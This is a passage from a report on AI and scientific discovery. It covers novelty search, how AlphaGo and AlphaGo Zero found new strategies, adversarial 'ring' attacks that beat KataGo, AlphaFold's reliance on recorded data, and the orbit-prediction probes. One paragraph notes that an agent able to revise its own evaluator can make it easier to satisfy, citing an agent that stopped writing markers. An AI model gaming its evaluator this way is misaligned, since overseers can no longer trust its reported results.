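Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, extend the criticism to scientific research. They point out that people usually give an AI system a complete task, including the question, the variables, the goal, the tools and an evaluator that scores the answer. The system may search well within those limits, but it can't find a property that its evaluator doesn't measure. If a laboratory in 1980 had scored ulcer drugs by how much they reduced stomach acid, no amount of searching would have led it to antibiotics.

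Yang and colleagues write that evaluators in science are often incomplete. Test answers can leak into training data, a simulator can contain errors, and a published effect may disappear when someone repeats the experiment. They want systems that can check the evaluator for faults, as well as the rest of the task. Such a system might find that two theories predict the same readings and that the laboratory needs a different instrument. It might also report that nobody can answer the question with current methods, which they count as useful progress if the evidence supports it.

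An agent allowed to revise its evaluator can also make it easier to satisfy, which is roughly what the agent that stopped writing the markers did. Yang and colleagues' main safeguard is to require evidence from an environment that the model cannot alter after seeing the result, and they also include independent checks and human oversight. So their proposal depends on contact with the world at least as heavily as Silver and Sutton's does.

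### Objections

The third row of the table shows the best-known weakness of novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could wander into the empty space outside. Each new direction led to a new finishing point, so a robot could keep scoring without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective search did no better, but the weakness still matters for science, because scientific problems usually resemble the open maze more than the closed one. Chemists often put the number of possible small, drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰, and almost all of them are both new and useless as medicines.

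Novelty search struggled when robots could behave in new ways without acquiring any skill that the goal required. The large number of possible behaviours did not cause the failure by itself. In the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of only the last one. This allowed far more distinct behaviours, yet novelty search worked about as well as before.

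Somebody also has to decide which differences matter. Describing each robot by where it finished was a good choice for a maze. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could look identical, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. In Hughes and colleagues' definition, what is interesting depends on which features the observer chooses to predict. That makes the judgement explicit, but someone still has to make it, as visitors to Picbreeder did.

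Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could now judge what is interesting, because they have absorbed people's sense of it from text. Clune, Stanley and Lehman helped to develop OMNI, a system that uses a language model to choose which tasks an agent should practise. Silver and Sutton's concern about marks given by people applies here too, since a judge that learned its taste from people is likely to share their blind spots. Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses, which suggests that using several judges would not help much.

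The judge in such a system decides only which ideas to try, and a test then determines whether they work. A judge with conventional tastes therefore does less harm than an evaluator with the same tastes, provided that it sometimes lets an odd idea through. The extent of the harm depends on how many tests can be run. If 1 per cent of the ideas that pass are odd, a program that runs 10,000 tests a day will try 100 odd ideas daily, while a laboratory that runs ten experiments a month will try one about every ten months.

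Another objection comes from AlphaGo, whose reward in training never changed. It got a point for winning and lost one for losing, yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended. It played against versions of itself, so its opponents got stronger as it improved. A fixed goal can apparently allow open-ended progress if the problems keep changing. Hughes and colleagues add that the rules of Go kept the search manageable, and that people could learn from the results largely because people had invented the game.

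## What produced new strategies in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

People who argue that discovery needs feedback cite AlphaGo more often than any other system. But AlphaGo also looked ahead, trying out many continuations before each move, which it could do because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly. Chemists can get feedback, though slowly, but they have no perfect rules for what happens in a flask. How well AlphaGo's example applies to chemistry therefore depends on how much feedback and looking ahead each contributed to its new strategies.

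In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts the number of positions in the full tree of possible games at roughly 10³⁶⁰, far too many for any computer to check. DeepMind built a program that examined only the promising branches and estimated how each would end.

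### How the first AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability. It first learned to imitate about 30 million moves that strong players had made on an online server, and then improved through self-play, or playing against versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from 30 million games that the improved policy network had played against itself.

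AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which repeats a short simulation many times before each move:

1. The program starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. It estimates who would win from there.
3. It adds that estimate to a running average for every move along the path.

At step 1, "most promising" means the move *a* with the highest value of

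*Q*(*a*) + *k* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is the average estimate so far for that move, *P*(*a*) the probability from the policy network, *n*(*a*) the number of simulations that have tried the move, *N* the number that have passed through the position, and *k* a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The term after *Q* is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours and the search has seldom tried. When the simulations end, the program normally plays the move it tried most often.

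### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would play it. The engineers found that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human choosing the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until this move convinced him it was creative.

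Dean explains that the figure came from the network that had learned to imitate people, which the search also used to suggest moves. Imitation therefore nearly kept AlphaGo from considering move 37. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose *k* is 1, the game is balanced, with all the averages near zero, and the policy network gives an ordinary move a probability of 0.5. After 10,000 simulations, 4,999 of which tried the ordinary move, its bonus is 0.5 × 100/5,000, or 0.01. A move with a probability of 0.0001 that the search has never tried has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100/1, which is also 0.01, so it is about to get its first trial. That trial halves its bonus. The search will keep trying the move only if the positions that follow look better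 than the alternatives.

The 2016 version of AlphaGo started from human games and drew its move suggestions from them, but it learned to judge the resulting positions from the results of its own games. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost 5–0 to an earlier version, said in a text on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo's decisions were free from the tradition and teaching of human play, which isn't quite right for the 2016 version.

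A low probability also doesn't show that people can't find a move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same probability, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won. Most moves to which a good imitator assigns a very low probability are bad, so AlphaGo and Lee both needed some way to recognise an exception.

### One cycle of self-play in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind removed the human games the following year. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that starts with random weights and a single network, which produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. It improves by repeating this cycle:

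1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For every position, the program records how often the search tried each move, and later adds who won the game.
3. The training program adjusts a copy of the network, using random positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

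At step 3, the adjustments reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

- *z* is the result of the game for the player whose turn it was, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- *v* is the network's prediction of *z*, a number between −1 and 1.
- **π** is the list of probabilities the search gave to the moves, based on how often it tried each one.
- **p** is the network's own list of probabilities for the same moves, before any search. To get **π**ᵀ log **p**, the program multiplies each number in **π** by the logarithm of its partner in **p** and adds up the results.
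- θ stands for the network's weights, ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares, and *c* for a small constant (0.0001) that discourages very large weights.

Suppose the network puts a player's prospects at 0.2 and the player wins. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Suppose also that there are two sensible moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 while the search gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The second term is then −(0.7 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.6), or about 0.79. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

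So the network learns to predict immediately the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search is stronger because it starts from those better predictions. The rules of the game supply only one result per game, and the search turns it into a detailed training target for every move.

The program also needs a way to find good moves that the network rates as very unlikely. Before each search in self-play, it mixes random noise into the network's probabilities, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. If the noise for a move is 0.04, a probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.04, or about 0.01. This hundredfold increase would lead the program to try a move as unlikely as move 37 early in the search.

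### The better imitator was the weaker player

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 3 days |
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
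| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Better at first | Beat the human-trained player within 24 hours |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but it lost to that network. A network that learns by imitation is penalized for departing from human play, even when the departure is an improvement. Suppose nine players in ten choose move A and the tenth chooses B, which wins more often. The network minimizes its penalty by giving A a probability of 0.9. Language models learn to predict the next word using the same penalty, −log *p*.

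The third row fits this reading, since the self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. The author manuscript states in one place that the human-trained network predicted winners better, which contradicts its own table.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The self-play program generated 4.9 million games in three days. At 150 moves a game, that is over 700 million positions, compared with the roughly 30 million human moves that trained the first AlphaGo. Those human moves came from amateur games on the KGS server. The self-play network also learned from moves chosen by a search, which were usually better than the network's own choices. Better human games might have narrowed the gap, but hundreds of millions of expert moves weren't available.

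After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

### Search, feedback and perfect rules

Silver and colleagues later trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it against its predecessors. On their scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

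| Program | Started from human games | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | No | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program. The Elo formula predicts that it would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against that program. Even so, the network alone was nearly as strong as the complete system that had beaten the European champion. Training had stored a great deal of skill in the weights, but superhuman play also needed search during the game.

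Search alone wasn't enough either. Earlier Go programs such as Pachi combined tree search with evaluation methods that people had designed, and they rarely beat the strongest amateurs. The network's design also mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added roughly 600 more.

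The AlphaGo Master result is the most useful one for thinking about language models. Master used nearly the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it began training on human games and used features designed by people. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Because it went on to learn from the results of games, starting from human data did not limit it to human ability. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but the two programs differed in several ways, so the margin doesn't show that the human games held Master back.

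Feedback and search are hard to separate, because the network learned from moves the search produced, and the search needed the network's predictions to be useful. Both depended on exact rules. The program could compute which moves were legal, what position each would lead to and who had won at the end, so it could test a move without playing it.

DeepMind's later systems relaxed some of these conditions. AlphaZero used one method for chess, shogi and Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, even though it didn't exploit the symmetry of the board as AlphaGo Zero had. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, but still won their match. Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had run with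 too little memory and an unusual time limit, but few doubted that AlphaZero's learned judgement was remarkable.

MuZero, published in 2020, planned without being given the rules. It learned its own model of what its moves would lead to, used that model to plan, and mastered Atari video games as well as board games. It still needed to play the actual games an enormous number of times, with a score at the end. Exact rules may therefore be the easiest part of the method to replace, while trials that can be repeated many times and a clear score have proved harder to do without. Dean lists practical successes that followed, including about 4 per cent better control of video compression at YouTube and gains of 5 to 30 per cent in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines. In these cases too, developers could measure the result automatically.

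### Whether people learned anything new

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players knew, then stopped using some of it. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. Over the following days it found five joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals memorise. Around hour 47 its most frequent sequence was one that professionals also use, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. Beginners learn early about ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

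*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such discoveries improved human play, using a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players from 1950 to 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also began to try new moves more often and earlier in the game. New moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but were associated with better play afterwards.

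The competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The method also has difficulty separating understanding from memorisation, because a Go program will rate highly the openings that players memorised from another program with similar preferences. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes another study, of nearly 750,000 moves, in which professionals made better decisions when they used strategies that an AI program suggested. This shows that the suggestions were good, but not that the professionals could have decided as well without them.

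Winning a game is a harder test, because it doesn't depend on a program's evaluation. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program that learned mostly by self-play. He started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points, and won two games to one. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he followed a joseki from the AI era for more than 50 moves without a mistake. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the professional Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with three stones. But Shin had called it impossible to beat AI in an even game before the match, and afterwards he said he still couldn't be confident of winning regularly with two stones. Three games by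 one exceptional player can't show how much professionals have improved, and no player from before AlphaGo faced KataGo for comparison.

The clearest evidence that people can learn machine-made ideas comes from a small chess study. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero's network that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions. This report counts a strategy as a discovery if it beats strong opponents and experts can confirm it. AlphaZero's ideas meet that definition, but other researchers had to extract some of them before anyone could use them.

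### The rings that KataGo overlooked

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exposed a weakness in self-play. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It doesn't play Go well by ordinary standards, but it lures KataGo into enclosing a group of the program's stones with a closed ring, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays on as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

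The most likely explanation is that two copies of a strong program rarely build such rings against each other, so the network's training games contain few of them. More search doesn't help much if the network wrongly evaluates every position the search reaches before the capture. Gaps like this are a familiar problem when learning from a fixed record, but they can also affect a learner that chooses its own moves, because its choices depend on which moves it already rates highly.

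KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65 per cent of games against the retrained program. After the developer added more examples, another version of the attack won 56 per cent, even though KataGo was running 65,536 simulations per move. For comparison, Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo can search about 26,000 variations in the 20 seconds it had for a move against Shin. People can easily handle these positions. Extra training reduced the weakness but did not remove it, so missing experience is probably not the whole cause. The network may also be bad at recognising that a large ring of stones forms one connected group.

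This weakness would be harder to notice in a laboratory. Go players can tell that KataGo has lost because the rules determine the winner. If a model trained on its own simulated experiments misjudged a whole family of compounds, nobody would find out until someone made one of them.

### What would show that the lesson carries over

Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems in the real world. If AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games averaged 150 moves, it ran about a trillion simulations in three days. A laboratory that ran one experiment every minute would need more than nine years to complete 4.9 million of them. Its measurements would also contain errors, whereas the rules of Go score every game exactly. Many scientific questions have no single measure of success. A compound may be strong but brittle,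 or a drug may relieve one symptom and cause another.

A laboratory version of Silver and colleagues' comparison could test whether the lesson holds despite these differences. Chemists could train three copies of the same model on everything published about one family of reactions. The first would get no further training. The second would also learn from 1,000 experiments that chemists had chosen, and the third from 1,000 experiments that it chose itself, one batch at a time. An independent laboratory would then test each copy's proposals for compounds that nobody had made.

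The lesson of AlphaGo would carry over if the copy that chose its own experiments did best despite becoming worse at predicting which conditions chemists would pick. The evidence would be stronger if some of that copy's winning recipes were ones the literature-only copy had rated very unlikely, as the imitation network rated move 37. If the copy with the chemists' experiments did just as well, feedback would have mattered but choosing the experiments would not have. If all three did equally well, the published record would have been enough for that family of reactions.

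## Learning from recorded measurements: AlphaFold and the planetary-orbit experiments

AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played itself, whereas AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from existing measurements. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Its success is evidence against the view that a learner must act before it can discover anything. But because AlphaFold learned from instrument readings rather than prose, it doesn't show that text is enough for discovery.

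### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. To find the shape, they usually have to purify the protein, grow crystals of it and work out the atoms' positions from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, say this takes months to years for each protein.

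Most laboratories deposit the protein structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. By 2021 it covered around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the sequences of billions. AlphaFold 2 trained on structures released up to April 2018. As Rothman (2023) notes in *Starting at Go*, its success depended on decades of this laboratory work.

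AlphaFold also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 20, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working unless position 85 changes as well. If the two positions change together across thousands of related proteins, they probably touch. Biologists were already using such patterns, but Jumper's team assembled a new collection of 2.2 billion sequences to search for them. During training, the program also had to predict hidden amino acids, much as a language model predicts words.

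Finally, the developers reused AlphaFold's own output. A first network predicted shapes for 355,993 sequences, and the developers kept the predictions that it scored as high-confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and one-quarter from the archive. The second network had less information to work from, such as a shorter piece of the protein or fewer related sequences, so it couldn't just copy the first. This resembles self-play, but nothing outside the program showed whether a prediction was right. Training on the predictions improved accuracy considerably, although the design already did well when it learned from the archive alone.

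The developers also designed parts of the network around the geometric fact that if one amino acid is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be far apart.

### The blind test of 2020

In the CASP competition, held since 1994, researchers use proteins' sequences to predict structures that laboratories have not yet published. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions improved slowly until 2016, and researchers still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories published later and that had no close relative in the training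 data.

These predictions meet this report's definition of a discovery because laboratories confirmed them. They are rather uniform, since each answers the same question about a different protein, but they show that a learner can make correct predictions well beyond the examples in a passive record without running an experiment.

The related sequences probably explain much of this. When a protein had fewer than about 30 of them, AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences, mostly from sources such as soil and seawater, the average score at CASP fell by 6.1 points out of 100, and the scores of a few proteins fell by more than 20. The sequences are, in a sense, the results of experiments. Mutations changed one amino acid after another, and natural selection removed most of the proteins that stopped working. Nobody chose these mutations,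 but the surviving sequences reflect the effects of far more of them than any laboratory could make.

### AlphaFold in 2026

Experimentally determined structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predicted structures, most of which nobody has checked. In 2026, researchers added almost two million predicted structures of proteins joined together, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

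AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the shape of a protein together with other molecules that attach to it, including possible drugs. Biologists call this co-folding. Its competitors include Boltz and Chai. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, another open-source program, which has produced an even larger atlas of proteins. KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l’équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini* reported in July that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team and that Jumper was leaving for Anthropic, but the program and the database continue.

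### Recall or physics

On PoseBusters, a standard test, AlphaFold 3 put about 81 per cent of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38 per cent for the previous best program. Two groups at the University of Basel have since asked how much of this accuracy comes from recall of its training data.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues collected 2,600 complexes, each a protein with one or more small molecules attached, for *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026, first circulated in 2025). Laboratories had published every complex after the training data for AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs ended. The researchers scored each complex's similarity to its nearest match in that data by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two have in common by the overlap between their small molecules. If the pockets match by 80 per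 cent and the molecules by 60 per cent, the score is 48 out of 100.

All four programs did well on complexes with high scores and much worse on those with low ones. In unfamiliar cases they usually found the right pocket but positioned the molecule wrongly within it. The unfamiliar complexes weren't harder in themselves. A conventional docking program, which fits molecules into pockets using approximate physics, did about equally well at every level of similarity when given the protein's true shape, though it wouldn't have that shape in real use. On familiar complexes, copying the molecule's position from the most similar known complex worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. Because 87 per cent of the complexes in PoseBusters score above 50, the 81 per cent mostly measures performance on familiar problems. Morehead and Cheng (2024) also found that AlphaFold 3 struggles when a molecule binds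 in a new way.

More data of the same kind didn't help much. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on unfamiliar complexes.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four programs on altered versions of an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In one version, they replaced every amino acid that touches the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds the ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket where ATP binds. The ATP should no longer stay in place in the first version or fit in the second. All four programs still put it in the same position after the glycine change, and two left it entirely inside the pocket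 after the phenylalanine change, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

They repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. When the model had originally placed the molecule correctly, it kept the molecule in the same position more than half the time, whichever change they made.

This is strong evidence that the programs rely heavily on recognising the protein, but the test partly covers something they had no chance to learn. The archive contains structures of complexes that formed and hardly any record of molecules that failed to bind, a gap similar to publication bias. The programs also have to place the molecule somewhere, with no option to leave it unbound. Masters and colleagues worked out from chemical principles what should happen to the altered proteins, without making them.

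The programs can still be useful despite their weakness on unfamiliar complexes. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three of them on molecules that bind to a protein from the COVID-19 virus. Each program placed more than half of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. According to the study, earlier searches that tested their candidates had found about as many new binding molecules, of about the same quality, with AlphaFold 2's predicted structures as with experimental ones.

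Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced in February 2026 that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar complexes in Škrinjar's collection. That group has only 76 complexes in the version that Polaris distributes as *Runs N' Poses*, so a success rate near one half would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, though a doubling would probably still be more than luck. The system is private, so outsiders can't easily check the claim or find out whether the system depended on unpublished measurements.

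AlphaFold 2 went further beyond its examples than these programs do. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest this is because it could learn from billions of related sequences, while no comparable data exist for drug-like molecules, most of which evolution never produced.

### Orbits without gravity

Nobody has a complete theory of protein folding to compare with what AlphaFold learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies planetary orbits, where the right theory is known. It tests whether a network that can predict orbits as well as Kepler's ellipses do has also learned something like Newton's law of gravity, which explains the ellipses.

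The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with errors on new systems thousands of times smaller than if it had assumed that the planets did not move.

Good predictions alone couldn't answer the question, so they devised a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in one way and not another. The probe works as follows:

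1. The researchers choose a theory and write down its state, meaning the quantities that decide what happens next. For Newton's theory, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a small dataset, here 100 examples, in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. They train a copy of the model a little further on this dataset and record its answers to new cases.
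4. They repeat this with 100 invented datasets and check whether the copies give similar answers to cases with similar states.

A hundred examples leave most answers open, so a model that relies on Newton's quantities should fill the gaps according to them. When the theory has a limited number of states and the answers are yes or no, the probe reduces to two scores:

- respecting state = P(same answer | same state)
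- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that always answered yes would get full marks on the first and zero on the second.

The orbit model did badly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

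where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsense. One had the force depend on cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), with no mention of distance. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

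They also ran the probe on networks that predict moves in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always chose a legal move. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing states, while an untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, and telling such boards apart helps little in predicting the next move. Even so, the trained transformer learned to identify which player had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained copy, so its training had taught it something useful about the board that the two scores don't measure.

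### Objections to the orbit study

One objection is that the positions alone don't determine the force. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but gravity accelerates all bodies equally, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit, and the orbit doesn't reveal the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model the true force at two moments in each test system. The model then only had to scale the force with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, in which each visibly moves the other, and again got a nonsensical law.

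A harder objection is that learning a law of force could not have improved the model's predictions, because the simulation left out the pulls between planets and Kepler's ellipses therefore fit its data perfectly. Newton's law was valuable because it also covered falling objects, the tides and the small pulls between planets, such as the one that led Le Verrier to Neptune. Recorded measurements favour a more general theory only if they include cases where the narrower one fails.

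*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failures to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into about 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The paper reports that three general assumptions fix the failures, including that nearby positions are alike and that recent moments matter most. It also finds that a model given a long history learns ellipses, as Kepler did, while one given a short history learns something like Newton's forces. The short history presumably doesn't show enough of the orbit for the model to trace the ellipse.

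Lemos and colleagues had already recovered the law of gravity from orbits in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. So the measurements can be enough if the learner starts with suitable assumptions. But the people who chose those assumptions knew what the answer should be. Someone working on an unsolved problem wouldn't know whether to shorten the history.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. In their sample prompt, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying that force by the squared distance from the origin, 728.3, gives about 0.0212, and dividing this by the squared distance at any other point gives the force there.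 The models mostly did poorly, even though Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training text. The test also depended on their persistence in writing out hundreds of numbers, and newer models might do better.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that the team was asking only whether models had made the leap from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they could. Some readers took the study to mean more than it does. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* said in its headline that AI models "are not ready to make scientific discoveries".

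### What the archive contains and what it leaves out

Recorded measurements contain details that no one has put into words. A paper may report that a drug sits in an enzyme's pocket, while the archive entry gives the position of every atom the experiment could locate. The patterns in related proteins are also far too large to describe in prose. Measurements can contradict an accepted theory, as those of Mercury's orbit did, but so can text that reports the numbers.

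But people chose what to measure. The largest cluster of similar complexes in Škrinjar's collection contains 171 structures of one COVID-19 enzyme, and the next contains 136 from a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs target. Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold predicts the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure" (PDB is the Protein Data Bank). That structure is usually the protein's natural shape, but the prediction also reflects which proteins laboratories wanted to study and could crystallise.

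The archive also has few results from experiments that deliberately changed something to find out why a molecule binds. Without them, a program can't easily tell whether a molecule sits in the pocket because of the amino acids that touch it or only because proteins of that family usually hold one there. Similarly, the ulcer survey couldn't show whether the bacterium caused the inflammation. Drug companies have many of the missing results, including tests in which molecules didn't bind, and Škrinjar and colleagues want the companies to release them for training.

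### Tests that could settle the question

A consortium called OpenBind plans to determine protein structures on a large scale, choosing its targets deliberately. Developers could train a program on 25,000 of its complexes, chosen to differ from those already in the archive, and compare the gain with Boltz-2's gain from the structures that laboratories happened to deposit. If the program did much better on unfamiliar complexes, the choice of measurements would matter more than their number. Developers could then let a program choose the next batch, to see whether its choices were better than the consortium's.

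A laboratory could also make some of the altered proteins that Masters and colleagues only simulated, and record which ones no longer bind their molecules. Developers could add the results for half of the protein families to a program's training data and test it on the other half. If the program then moved molecules out of ruined pockets in families it hadn't trained on, its earlier training data had been missing the results of deliberate changes. If it did so only in families it had trained on, such results would not be enough, and developers would probably need to build in more physics.

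The orbit question could be answered using only computer simulations. One model could learn from recorded solar systems in which the planets pull on one another, while another could add a planet anywhere in a simulated system and observe how the others moved. If only the second model's forces followed Newton's law, the ability to choose what to observe would explain the difference.

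## What models have inferred from text alone

AlphaFold learned from atomic positions and gene sequences, so its success doesn't show whether a reader of ordinary prose could make discoveries. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, tried to do this in the 1980s. He had no laboratory and saw no patients, but he proposed two medical treatments by reading other people's papers.

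### Swanson's method

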